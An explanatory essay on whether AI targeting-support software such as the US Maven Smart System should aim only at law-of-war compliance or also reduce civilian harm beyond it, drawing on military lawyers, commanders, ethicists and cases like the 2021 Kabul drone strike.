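# Should AI targeting support aim only to comply with the law of war, or to reduce civilian harm further?

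## How strikes are chosen, where AI helps, and what the law requires at least

Military targeting means choosing what to attack and which weapon to use. Armed forces long relied on analysts, maps and lawyers for this. Over the past decade they have added artificial intelligence (AI) software that identifies objects in drone and satellite footage, ranks possible targets and matches a weapon to each. The law of war, also known as the law of armed conflict or international humanitarian law, limits what a force may attack and how much harm to civilians it may accept. Two lawful attacks on the same target can still kill very different numbers of civilians. Whoever builds or buys targeting software must therefore decide whether it should only keep strikes lawful or also favour those that kill fewer civilians.

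Houston Cantwell, an American pilot who later became a brigadier general, faced such a choice in 2010, with no AI involved. He was flying one of two F-16s over an army convoy in Afghanistan when gunmen in a town fired on it from four directions. By his account in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, dropping 500-pound bombs on the gunmen's buildings would have complied with the law and his orders, but would also have destroyed the buildings next door, with an unknown number of people inside. The gunfire was doing little damage, so he and his wingman held off. An AC-130 gunship arrived 15 minutes later and took out the firing positions.

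Software that ranked those two options by time to strike would have put the bombs first, while ranking them by expected civilian deaths would have put the gunship first. A program that only screened out unlawful strikes would have shown both in no particular order. The 15-minute wait did soldiers little harm only because the gunmen were missing. If the gunmen had been hitting the trucks, soldiers would have been hurt during the wait.

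### From detection to assessment

Armed forces divide the targeting process into different steps, which in practice overlap and repeat. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several published doctrines into four phases: setting goals, developing targets and matching weapons to them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. The decision to use force can originate in any of the first three.

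The best-documented example of AI in this process is the US Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. A Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). NATO has its own version.

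Finding a target used to be mostly a matter of gathering data, but drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than analysts could watch. Maven runs computer-vision models over live feeds and draws a yellow box around each potential target, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Language models came later, and Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can now have the system list targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. Blanchard and Bruun describe software that finds individuals by inference, flagging people whose daily habits correlate with those of people already under suspicion.

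Next, someone has to verify that the object in the yellow box matches its label and is a lawful target. Maven shows the label to an analyst, who accepts or corrects it. CSIS says this speeds up decisions without making them less rigorous, but offers no error rates to support this. Blanchard and Bruun are more worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, which can lead the analyst to approve labels passively.

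To help choose a weapon, a recommendation algorithm in Maven proposes and ranks the aircraft or other units that could make the strike. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user compares them on measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel. CSIS's partial list of these measures doesn't include expected civilian deaths, though CSIS says the interface brings in information on civilian populations. The choice of weapon matters a good deal for civilians. The American commander David Deptula told Defense Daily, a trade publication, that when Iraqi forces parked anti-aircraft missiles beside mosques in the years before the 2003 invasion, he had his aircraft carry 500-pound bombs filled with cement, which could wreck a launcher without exploding.

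Then comes the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of harm to civilians near the target. The Joint Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), a US instruction that a classified version has since replaced, sets out five levels of analysis, and an analyst climbs only as far as the case requires:

- Level 1 is an initial look at what stands near the target.
- Level 2 applies general figures for precision-guided weapons.
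- Level 3 works with the effects of particular weapons.
- Level 4 refines that analysis.
- Level 5 produces a number of expected casualties, from tables of population density and a casualty factor for each class of weapon.

All of this assumes that the target is valid. Under the instruction, positively identifying the target is mainly the job of people other than the analyst who makes the estimate, so a strike can hit the wrong building even if the estimate has no errors.

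Palantir's Collateral Concern Check helps with part of this step by searching a circle around the proposed target for places such as schools, hospitals and housing. Other Palantir software can add recent AI detections of civilians once a user confirms them. A Palantir engineer told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the customer decides how wide the circle is, which databases to search beyond a standard list of protected sites, and how many times to run the check. How thorough the search is therefore depends on the customer's choices.

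The accuracy of civilian harm estimates is hard to judge. Larry Lewis, who wrote a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, told Defense Daily that predicted and actual harm differ and that the Pentagon should measure by how much. A Pentagon spokesman responded that isolating the effect of one tool was generally not practical. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, recalled using old census figures. If software uses estimates like these to minimize harm, their errors will affect its choices.

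The public record on Maven covers legal review less than any other step. Military lawyers advise and a commander decides. CSIS mentions a "policy library" in Maven that runs on a language model, but it covers the rules on sharing intelligence with allies, not whether a strike is lawful. Outside Maven, one US start-up has advertised a chatbot to help choose munitions. Its training material includes military doctrine and the law of war.

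Maven now puts approval and the order to fire on the same screen as the other steps. Before Maven, staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, according to an assessment quoted by CSIS. A force can use this gain in efficiency to work more carefully or to carry out more strikes. In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, US forces used Maven to help hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what CSIS says was possible before.

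After a strike, Maven's users watch its effects through the same sensors, and Klare reports that the system can go through damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. Counting dead civilians is separate, much slower work. Garlasco said that US forces stopped conducting on-the-ground investigations of strikes in 2015, which leaves little to check the forecasts against.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

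Maven is decision support, which means it informs or recommends and a person makes the targeting decision. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets with no further human input. If it mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks the civilian. Blanchard and Bruun point out that the same mistake by decision support leads to harm only when a person believes the output and acts on it. The safeguards therefore differ, and with decision support much depends on whether the user has the time and information to disagree.

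The line between them can depend on a setting. The US Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which the system does. Palantir's platform is also close to the line. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports that once a person approves a target, the software can handle the remaining steps through to the weapon. In one example from the company, the message went directly to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm by releasing the missile.

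### The three basic rules

Distinction means that a force may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians are lawful targets only while they take a direct part in the fighting. In 2023 the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual's guidance on the presumption that people and objects are civilian and on the precautions for verifying that they are not, as Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* describes.

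Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", in the words of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. The test is what the attacker could expect beforehand. In March 2017 a US bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, killing more than 100 civilians. The general who approved the strike had not known civilians were there, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known.

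The duty to take precautions in attack requires a force to verify the target, choose the means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and cancel the attack or warn civilians when circumstances require it. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012) state in *Precautions in Attack* that the general rule of customary law is that an attacker must take all feasible precautions to avoid, and in any event to minimize, incidental harm to civilians. This rule binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, considering both military and humanitarian factors.

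The *Tallinn Manual*, a restatement of the law of war for cyber operations by a group of experts, separates the rules on proportionality and precautions, which are easily confused. Under the precautions rule, an attacker must take feasible steps to minimize civilian harm even when the expected harm would not be excessive. So if the pilots in the convoy case could feasibly have waited for the gunship, using the bombs may have been unlawful regardless of what their orders allowed. Much of the disagreement over what AI should aim for is about how much the word "feasible" requires of an attacker.

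### Lists, cut-offs and orders

Commanders do not work from those rules alone. They also work from instruments that turn the rules into something a staff officer can check.

A no-strike list is a database of protected places such as schools, hospitals and religious sites. Under the Joint Staff instruction, each US regional commander keeps the list for that region, and intelligence agencies supply entries. A listed place can lose its protection, for example if the enemy starts to fight from it, and the instruction has a procedure for changing its status. The list only records protection that comes from the law, and it is sometimes outdated, so a school's absence from the list doesn't remove its protection.

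Rules of engagement are orders on when the military may use force, and they can be stricter than the law. Deptula recalled that early in the Afghan war, no aircraft could drop a bomb without approval from the four-star general in charge of Central Command. Planners told him that approving a target in Syria in 2015 could take more than 45 days, because the restrictions for some targets required complete certainty that there would be no collateral damage.

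The casualty cut-off is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval. On the first night of the Afghan war in October 2001, an armed drone had the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in view, but a military lawyer stopped the shot because four unidentified people stood near him. Peter Gersten, an air force officer who was in the room, told Defense Daily that Central Command held a conference a few months later to agree on numbers in advance, largely so that commanders could overrule such objections. The cut-off was 30 in the 2003 Iraq war and zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration. By then it had become a restraint, which Deptula says went far beyond what international law requires.

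Needing a superior's approval may not be much of a restraint. Gersten, who by 2015 was a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State, remembers calling his superior at night for authority to risk 15 civilian deaths and being told every time to use his own judgement.

The Pentagon dropped civilian casualty cut-offs from its doctrine in 2018, calling them neither effective nor useful. Garlasco thought they served little purpose while nobody could trust the estimates behind them. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, disagreed, saying that in his experience harm falls when superiors give commanders a low number. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch valued the number because it made people discuss which losses were acceptable.

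### Legal duties and withdrawable policies

Most of the restraint that goes beyond the law is policy, which a government can change by rewriting an instruction. The casualty cut-off was dropped this way, with little public notice. A government cannot release itself from the rule of proportionality by the same means, because that rule is law.

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted an action plan on civilian harm mitigation, meaning policies and staff to prevent, assess and respond to civilian harm, including harm from lawful attacks. The plan had 133 actions under 11 objectives. The Pentagon's inspector general, DoD OIG (2026), found real progress up to February 2025, when two senior officials proposed major changes. By April 2026 the secretary had announced no decision on the proposals, but parts of the department had already ended funding for the plan's data platform, stopped holding its steering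 committee and lost or reassigned many of its staff. More than 30 people left the centre that Congress had ordered the Pentagon to run for this work, according to The Intercept (2026). One of them, Wes Bryant, believes that what remains exists mostly so that officials can say they are following the law.

Congress requires the Pentagon by statute to have a policy on civilian casualties. The policy is formally still in force, and a June 2026 memo from the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War (2026), cites it. But the inspector general warned that the department may no longer be complying with it, and the under secretary for policy rejected the recommendation to draw up a plan for meeting the statute. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) raises the possibility that the program will be partly restored.

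Targeting software has the same problem. If restraint beyond what the law requires consists of a search radius or a threshold in a menu, an official can remove it with even less formality than it took to drop the cut-offs.

### Floor, ceiling and four positions

In this debate, the "floor" is the least a force must do for an attack to be lawful. The "ceiling" is further harm reduction, which means sparing civilians whom the law would allow an attack to endanger. "Ceiling" here means the highest aim, not a cap on effort.

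The convoy case separates four positions fairly well. The first is that complying with the law is enough, so software should screen out unlawful strikes, show the pilot both the bombs and the gunship, and leave any further restraint to commanders and governments. The second is that AI should go beyond the law by looking for the gunship and recommending it, provided the delay would do little harm. The third is that the law already requires harm to be minimized, so a pilot who can feasibly wait 15 minutes must wait, and the extra restraint is part of complying with the law. The fourth is that neither goal should be left to optimization, because a person must judge how much danger to the convoy the neighbours' lives are worth, and answer for that judgement.

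## The view that lawful is enough

The strongest case that targeting software need only keep strikes lawful comes from senior American officers and military lawyers, though they have written much more about rules for soldiers than about software. They would keep the law of war, but they argue that the US military spent two decades fighting under rules far stricter than the law, that many people now mistake those rules for the law, and that an army used to such restrictions could lose a large war.

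### The eighteenth gap

In 2017 a US Army study listed seventeen ways years of fighting insurgents and terrorists had left the Army unready for conventional war. Lieutenant General Charles Pede, then the Army's top lawyer, and Colonel Peter Hayden added another in a 2021 article, *The Eighteenth Gap*, arguing that soldiers and the public could no longer distinguish the law of war from the policies and commentary that had built up around it. In *Violent, Vicious, and Fast*, the Harvard law professor Naz Modirzadeh (2025) calls the article the most influential text among the military lawyers now preparing for large-scale combat, meaning high-intensity war between comparable armed forces.

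Pede and Hayden wanted to protect a commander's "legal maneuver space", the range of action that the law leaves open. Duke University's *LTG Pede on the COIN/CT “hangover”; ROE, war-sustaining targets, and much more!* reproduces a 2020 speech in which Pede had explained the idea. He compared the law of war to a doorway and rules of engagement to the eye of a needle. He thought the narrow rules made sense in Iraq and Afghanistan, because the enemy blended into the population and a single civilian death could threaten the whole operation. Staff on secure bases there watched a target for hours before a strike.

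Officers who were captains in those wars are now colonels and generals. Pede feared that such an officer would see a column of tanks and stop to ask who could authorize the bomb's release and which superior could accept the expected civilian deaths. The law requires the officer to weigh those deaths but not to call headquarters about them, and the tanks may get away or open fire during the call.

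Pede gives an example in *Mind the Gap* (2024), an essay for the West Point blog Articles of War. In 2020 he spoke with six senior infantry commanders who had just finished a large training exercise. In one firefight during the exercise, mortar and artillery fire had hit them from a city the enemy had fortified, and they hadn't fired back. They first told him that they had seen themselves as acting in self-defence. They also admitted that they had believed they could return fire but had "double-checked with higher headquarters". This alarmed Pede because self-defence is irrelevant in a war against a declared enemy force. Soldiers may attack enemy combatants on sight, even ones who are asleep or digging a trench, unless they are surrendering or out of the fight.

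Six officers in one exercise can't show how common the habit is, but others report it too. Modirzadeh quotes Major Jason Young, who wrote from an Army training centre that brigades there routinely lost most of their combat power because they confused the harm-mitigation policies of past wars with the law. Exercises have no real civilians in them, so they show the military losses from holding fire better than the civilian harm it prevents.

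Pede's wartime example fits his argument less well. In eastern Ukraine in 2014, a drone hovered over two Ukrainian battalions for about 30 seconds before Russian artillery opened fire. The Ukrainian commanders hesitated to fire back, and within three minutes both battalions were in ruins, with 23 dead and 93 wounded. The attack shows how fast such a war moves, but the commanders hesitated because they had orders not to provoke Russia, rather than out of concern for civilians.

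### Pede's cautions about harm mitigation

In December 2023 the Pentagon turned much of its 2022 action plan on civilian harm into a standing instruction for all the services. Pede responded to the instruction in a 2024 essay that raises three cautions.

The first is that the instruction is policy and creates no new legal duty. Pede can imagine fighting so intense that none of its procedures would come into play. He describes an enemy assault from the edge of a town, in which American troops must fire into occupied buildings to survive and may not know whether civilians are still inside. The troops must still follow the rule of proportionality, but they will apply it quickly and with little information.

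Pede predicts that writers, officials and even soldiers will mistake the policy for a new legal standard, and that critics will later claim it binds the United States. In 2021, he and Hayden described how this could happen. Customary international law forms when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it, so a policy of restraint that lasts long enough could "ripen" into an obligation. Because that belief is essential, however, a government can remain free to abandon the practice by stating that it acts from policy alone, as Pede himself says the instruction does.

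His second caution is that new staff and checks may make commanders feel watched and so hesitate, and those who already worry about scrutiny will worry more. The third is that harm-mitigation staff who report up a separate chain may create distrust between headquarters, because the units they join may treat them as observers for someone else.

In their 2021 article, Pede and Hayden assumed that the people they disagreed with meant well. In 2024 Pede wrote that any effort to protect civilians better was "assuredly a good thing", and most of his advice is about making the new policy work by hiring the right people, training with them before a war, and giving commanders confidence in them. Critics have sometimes made this school sound cruder than it is. World Politics Review's *Get the U.S. Military Out of the Counterterrorism and Nation-Building Business*, for example, summed up the premise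 of the 2021 article as a story of "lily-livered humanitarian do-gooders" and others tying the military's hands.

Pede also tells a story from Mogadishu in 1993, when he was a young legal adviser. Somali militants had ambushed an American convoy, and a grenade had just landed among the soldiers without exploding. The brigade commander ordered helicopters to fire. Pede got as far as "But, Sir" before the commander looked at him and changed the order to warning shots into a wall. The crowd of fighters and civilians scattered, and the convoy got back with no casualties on either side that Pede knew of. He offers this as an example of American restraint, but it also shows that a lawyer's interruption during a firefight made things better for everyone present.

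### A hundred thousand aimpoints

David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, makes a more practical argument. Over 43 days, the coalition struck around 40,000 aimpoints (the exact spots at which planners direct weapons), or about 930 a day. In *Airpower, Law and the Warfighter’s Perspective*, Deptula (2023) expects 100,000 or more aimpoints in a war with China around Taiwan. But during the campaign against Islamic State, approving a single target could take longer than the entire 1991 war.

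China would also use jamming and decoys, and its air defences would keep out the drones that once supplied hours of video. The methods American forces used for 20 years to reduce harm to civilians need time and information, and Deptula thinks commanders would have too little of both. He calls the Pentagon's 2022 plan "backward-looking" for this reason.

He applies the argument to AI in his interview with Air & Space Forces Magazine. He welcomes tools that check for civilians near a target and calls them "very, very useful". But he wouldn't use them against an invasion fleet crossing the Taiwan Strait, or in strikes on lines of communication inside China. With thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day, he said, "They're just not applicable." He expects no civilians near the most valuable individual target, which he says would be a general in a deep bunker.

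These examples don't all support the same conclusion. A fleet at sea has few civilians around it, so a check would find little and take little effort. A check matters more for the lines of communication between Chinese cities, because civilians travel on railways and bridges and live beside them. High volume is also a weaker objection to checks by software than to checks by people. A program can search the area around a target thousands of times, and human vetting was the slow part of the old process. On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces using Maven exceeded the daily average of 1991.

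A better objection is that the information may be poor. If the drones are gone and the data are weeks old, a program may still produce an exact-looking estimate of deaths, and a commander may give up a good target because of it. But an American defence official, speaking anonymously to the same magazine, thought that in the same conditions anything that made the disaster even slightly smaller was worth considering, because speed puts civilians at much higher risk and jamming could send weapons off course into them.

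Deptula calls for lawyers to help design AI weapons "at the algorithmic level", so that American values go into whatever the military fields. He doesn't say whether those values should include more restraint than the law requires.

Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, has gone further than Pede or Deptula. On 30 September 2025 he told hundreds of generals and admirals at Quantico, Virginia, that he would replace "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement" with "common sense, maximum lethality, and authority for warfighters". Most of the speech, printed as *READ: Hegseth's Speech to Generals and Admirals*, was about fitness, discipline and promotion, but he also asked for "more AI in everything". He didn't name any rule that had caused deaths or lost battles, and his remarks on rules of engagement didn't mention the law of war.

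Pede considers rules of engagement indispensable and expects to have them even in a war between states. He also said in 2020 that soldiers have a legal and moral duty to minimize suffering as far as they can while winning. Given two lawful options that would both do the job, a program built around that duty would look for the less harmful one, while a program that pursued "maximum lethality" with the law as its only limit would choose the deadlier one. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy memorandum addressed limits more directly by calling for AI models that the military may put to any lawful use.

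### A limit that outlasts its war

The case for the legal minimum gets stronger when a stricter limit is built into software. Suppose that during a counterinsurgency campaign, developers build a program that drops every option expected to kill more than one civilian. If the rule were a written order, a commander could see that it was meant for a different war and ask for a change, or break it in an emergency and answer for that later. But the program doesn't show the options it drops, so a commander facing a tank column sees two ways to stop it instead of five and has no reason to suspect that the other three exist.

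A low ranking would be even harder to notice. If the program gives heavy weight to expected civilian deaths, it may put the tank column far down the list of targets without blocking a strike on it. And if the enemy has cut communications, nobody at headquarters can adjust the weight.

Even rules on paper take work to change. When Deptula ran the no-fly zone over northern Iraq in 1998, his aircrews needed his specific authorization to use any weapon, even against a missile site that had just fired at them. He rewrote the rules to let the mission commander in the air decide, but kept the power to stop an attack. He studied the document for weeks, then flew to Ankara to go through all 25 pages with the Turkish general staff, whose approval he needed because the aircraft flew from Turkey. Changing a limit in a targeting program shared by several allies could involve a similar negotiation.

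People who think complying with the law is enough can therefore argue that the targeting system should have only the rules that apply in every war built in. Any further limits would go into orders, which a commander can tighten in an occupied city and loosen when an armoured division attacks.

But a program can also be too permissive for the war it ends up in. One tuned for a war over Taiwan and later used in a counterinsurgency would let through strikes that Pede thinks could ruin the campaign. He calls the strict rules of the Iraq and Afghan wars "absolutely necessary" for their setting. His argument is a good reason to let someone in command change any limit stricter than the law, but not to leave such limits out or set them at the legal minimum by default. Palantir's check for protected sites is already adjustable in this way.

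### Whether the minimum stays in one place

The first position also depends on knowing where the legal minimum is. Modirzadeh's study suggests that American military lawyers are changing that minimum, or at least what people take it to be. She read their articles alongside military doctrine and talked with current and former legal advisers in the United States and allied countries. She thinks the lawyers act in good faith, and she doesn't judge whether their reading of the law is correct.

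These lawyers keep all three basic rules, she finds, but drop most of the practice that had grown up around them. Under distinction, US policy had come to require positive identification of targets and central legal review. These lawyers would accept less certainty and let junior commanders decide on the spot. On proportionality, they count national survival as part of the military advantage, which makes more civilian deaths easier to justify. They accept the duty to take precautions, but argue that fewer precautions are feasible in a fast war because a warning gives away surprise and a legal review takes too long. On their view, she writes, the minimum protection the law requires is also the most that civilians get.

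Each of these readings would change a setting in a targeting program, such as the level of confidence required before it labels something a target. Two programs designed only to comply with the law could therefore allow very different strikes. Modirzadeh expects the newer readings, if the United States adopts them, to permit significantly more death and destruction than the readings held by many other states and the Red Cross.

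One of her sources gives a practical example of the adjustment. Gail Curley and Paul Golden, two Army lawyers who helped run exercises in Europe, wrote in 2018 that low cut-offs for casualties would send too many decisions up the chain of command in a major war. As a short-term fix, they proposed keeping a cut-off but setting it high, and giving authority to exceed it to the lowest possible level.

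Modirzadeh's evidence is mostly what military lawyers write and say. She doesn't measure how many of them agree, or whether any strike went ahead because of the new reading. She calls her account of how the movement will spread partly speculative.

Her concern has some support inside the Army. Colonel Ryan Dowdy, then head of the national security law division in the office of the Army's top lawyer, accepts that the eighteenth gap exists. But in Articles of War's *Multi-Domain Operations* (2024), he reports that some leaders have begun to overcorrect. They expect looser policies in a large war and confuse those policies with the law. This is the same confusion that Pede and Hayden described, but in the permissive direction. Dowdy doesn't say how often it happens.

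Outside scrutiny is one way to catch such mistakes, and Modirzadeh thinks the new approach would allow less of it. In August 2021 a US drone strike on a car in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military believed the car carried explosives. A New York Times investigation suggested that it carried containers of water, and the Pentagon then admitted that the driver was an aid worker with no known ties to armed groups. Modirzadeh doubts that the Pentagon would have reviewed the strike without that pressure. Without a review, a program that learns what counts as a lawful target from the military's records would have learned the original error.

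People also disagree about what the law already requires. Camilla Cooper, another critic of counterinsurgency habits whom Modirzadeh quotes, concedes that some of the extra steps taken in those wars "may even be legally required because they are feasible". If so, a program designed only to comply with the law would still have to include those steps.

### Who supplies the judgement

The first position leaves further restraint to people, so it matters whether they will exercise any. Modirzadeh retells a scenario from a 2025 article by Lieutenant General Milford Beagle and two Army lawyers. In it, a fictional Major Casey has found probable enemy weapons in what may be apartment buildings. The weapons are high on his list of priority targets, but a strike could kill tens of civilians, or a hundred. Casey has authority to approve the strike. He goes through the principles of the law one by one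 and concludes that it's lawful, but he still hesitates. He remembers how much criticism followed American strikes on Afghan drug labs in 2019. His lawyer isn't with him, and the link to his division has been down for four hours.

Beagle and his co-authors see Casey's hesitation as a habit that training should remove. Modirzadeh points out that other people would see it as the last chance for moral reflection before the bombs fall. A program that only screened for legality wouldn't help Casey much, because he has already worked out that the strike is lawful and is now trying to decide whether to carry it out.

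Doyle Hodges, a retired naval officer who teaches at the Naval War College, worries that officers are losing the habit of asking that second question. In his 2026 book, he calls the trend "military legalism", which he defines as justifying the use of force by legal reasoning in place of traditional professional judgement. *Legal-ism Mission Creep* (Forst, 2026), a review by an Army lawyer who advised commanders in Iraq, sets out the argument. A traditional officer would ask whether a strike was necessary, humane and honourable, whereas a legalistic one looks only for a legal category that the strike fits. The legal minimum then becomes the standard for the decision, even where military expertise would have found a more effective and more ethical option.

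Forst's main example is a strike near Baghuz, Syria, in March 2019. An American F-15E dropped a 500-pound bomb on a crowd of women and children beside the Euphrates, and two 2,000-pound bombs on the survivors. About 70 people died, most of them civilians. The special operations unit that called in the strike had claimed self-defence, which allowed it to skip the slower review meant to limit civilian harm. By late 2018 the unit was claiming self-defence for more than 70 percent of its strikes. An Air Force lawyer who watched the video reported a possible war crime, but the unit assessed its own conduct and found it lawful.

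Baghuz shows what can happen when a legal label alone lets a strike go through a faster process. Targeting software could create the same incentive to use the label if a user could bypass the civilian harm check by selecting "self-defence" from a menu. Because the legality of the strike is disputed, Baghuz doesn't show what happens when a force faithfully meets the legal minimum.

Hodges's evidence that legalism is widespread is fairly thin. He counts military lawyers and tracks their growing role in operations and officer education, but as Forst notes, the figures rely heavily on a single Navy workload survey from 2007. Hodges also doesn't think legal reasoning is always harmful. He praises the 2006 counterinsurgency manual, which officers drafted with the help of lawyers, journalists and human rights groups, as a case where law and professional judgement supported each other.

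Legalism can also make soldiers hold fire. Hodges describes Marine commanders in Beirut in the early 1980s who had no lawyers on the ground, yet justified their restraint by parsing the rules on self-defence. He admits that they may have been acting honourably. Pede's six infantry commanders sound similar, since they too invoked self-defence and then sought someone's permission. Pede would teach officers the law so well that they act on it with confidence, while Hodges would want them to keep thinking after they have learned it.

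The first position relies on commanders having time to consider whether each lawful strike is worth carrying out. If a war with Deptula's 100,000 aimpoints leaves no time to estimate the civilian harm from each strike, it leaves no time for that either. Most of the restraint would then have to come from decisions that somebody made beforehand, in the orders or in the software.

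## The view that AI should reduce harm further than the law requires

People who hold the second position want those decisions to favour civilians. They want a targeting system to rule out unlawful strikes and then search the lawful options for one that would kill fewer people, much as Houston Cantwell did when he held his bombs and waited for the gunship. The moral argument for this is far older than targeting software, and much of the practical side was official American policy between 2022 and early 2025.

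### What soldiers owe civilians they may lawfully kill

A force that obeys the rule of proportionality can still kill people who have done nothing to deserve it. The usual moral defence is the doctrine of double effect, which comes from medieval Catholic theology. It allows an act with a good and a bad effect if the act is legitimate in itself, the person intends only the good effect, the bad effect isn't a means to the good one, and the good is large enough to justify the bad. An officer might shell an ammunition dump knowing that the blast will kill the family next door. If he doesn't want them dead and gains nothing from their deaths, the only remaining question is whether destroying the dump is important enough to justify killing them.

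Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher, thought this was too lenient on the officer. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he added the condition that the officer must also try to minimize the harm he foresees, "accepting costs to himself". On Walzer's account, the officer owes the family care even when the shelling is permissible, so he should have worked to prevent their deaths.

Walzer draws his examples from men who accepted more danger to themselves to protect civilians. Frank Richards, a British infantryman in the First World War, described clearing a French village where civilians were hiding in some of the cellars. The safest method for the soldiers was to throw a grenade down the steps and look afterwards. Richards and his comrades shouted first, which gave any German below a chance to come up shooting. At one cellar they had shouted twice and were about to pull the pins when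 a young woman answered. Walzer also cites the Free French airmen who bombed targets in occupied France from low altitude, where they could aim better but were easier to hit.

Walzer argued that soldiers should accept risk to protect civilians, up to roughly the point where any more would doom the operation or cause losses too heavy for it to be repeated.

In *Military Ethics of Fighting Terror* (2005), Asa Kasher, a philosopher who helped write the Israeli army's code of ethics, and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin argued that soldiers should not have to take this risk. They reasoned that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, often a conscript, and that the state needs a compelling reason to put him in more danger. In their ranking of the people whose lives an army should protect, foreign civilians who live among terrorists, in territory the state doesn't control, came below the state's own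 soldiers. They held that the army still had a duty to spare those civilians, but should not risk soldiers' lives to do so.

Walzer and the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit answered Kasher and Yadlin in the New York Review of Books in 2009. They imagined Hezbollah fighters seizing a kibbutz in northern Israel, with either Israelis, foreign volunteers or villagers from southern Lebanon trapped inside. They thought the army should fight with the same care in each case, because the trapped people are equally innocent. Kasher and Yadlin replied that a state has special duties to its own citizens.

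It does have them, but a ranking is a crude way to express them. A strict ranking would let an army endanger any number of foreign civilians to spare one soldier a small risk, and only the rule of proportionality would stop it. Walzer's condition, by contrast, is too vague, since nobody can program "as far as possible" without deciding how much added danger to soldiers one civilian life is worth.

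The two sides disagree less than they seem to about many of the strikes that AI now supports. A crew firing a missile from a hundred miles away is in no more danger if it picks a smaller warhead or waits until a street empties. Kasher and Yadlin do not object to care that puts soldiers in no extra danger, so their view also implies that the crew should choose the less harmful option. The two sides still disagree when the delay lets a rocket launcher escape and fire on troops the next day, because waiting then endangers soldiers whom nobody considered when the crew made its decision.

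### Misidentification and the Kabul strike

An attacker who wants to reduce civilian harm needs to know what causes it. Larry Lewis, whose doubts about casualty forecasts came up earlier, has spent much of his career studying this question at CNA, a research organisation that works mainly for the US military. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), which he wrote with Andrew Ilachinski, examines how past incidents unfolded and where software might have interrupted them.

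They separate harm to bystanders near a real target from misidentification, in which the attacker takes civilians for the enemy. In Lewis's earlier studies of Afghanistan, misidentification was a leading cause of the deaths. A collateral damage estimate, which takes the target as given, can't catch it. Lewis and Ilachinski proposed several uses of AI that would deal with one problem or the other:

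- Watch the live video and alert the crew when people walk or drive into the area.
- Compare the images behind the collateral damage estimate with newer ones, and flag anything that has changed.
- Warn that the vehicle on the screen may not be the one the crew was following earlier.
- Recognize protective symbols, such as a red cross on a roof, that a tired analyst could miss.

The drone strike that killed an aid worker and nine other civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows what such tools could do and where they would struggle. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans, and US forces expected another attack. Intelligence pointed to a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. A drone crew followed one for about eight hours as the aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, drove it on errands and loaded containers.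 The watchers interpreted each stop as preparation for a bombing, and they fired when he pulled into his family's courtyard.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated and found no violation of law. He blamed communication failures and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. He also found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, though he thought a viewer would have had to be looking for a child to see it.

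Software analyzing the same feed might have flagged that child, and two minutes is enough time to hold fire. But a detector sensitive enough to catch one figure in a courtyard would raise alarms all day over a city of several million people, and crews learn to ignore frequent alarms. The warning about mistaken vehicles would probably have helped less, because the crew had a description of a car from intelligence but no earlier footage to compare.

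A program that only tried to minimize estimated collateral deaths would have wrongly counted Ahmadi as an enemy, so his death would not have added to the estimate. In a case like this, AI does more good by flagging signs that the target has been misidentified than by recommending a smaller bomb.

If Said was right about the law, a screen that checked only for legal compliance would have allowed the strike that killed ten civilians. This is a strong argument for reducing harm further than the law requires, although some people who think the law already requires minimizing harm would dispute his finding.

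### The 2022 action plan and Instruction 3000.17

Press investigations of strikes in Kabul and Syria led Lloyd Austin, then secretary of defence, to order a plan to reduce civilian harm. He ordered it in January 2022 and published it that August. The plan adopted 61 of the 68 recommendations that nine earlier studies had made on the subject.

The plan's 11 objectives covered far more than attacks themselves. Some called for a steering committee, permanent posts and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which was to collect lessons and help commands apply them. Others dealt with investigating harm, responding to victims and working with allies. Commands and offices had until September 2025 to finish the 133 actions, 73 of which were scheduled for fiscal 2023.

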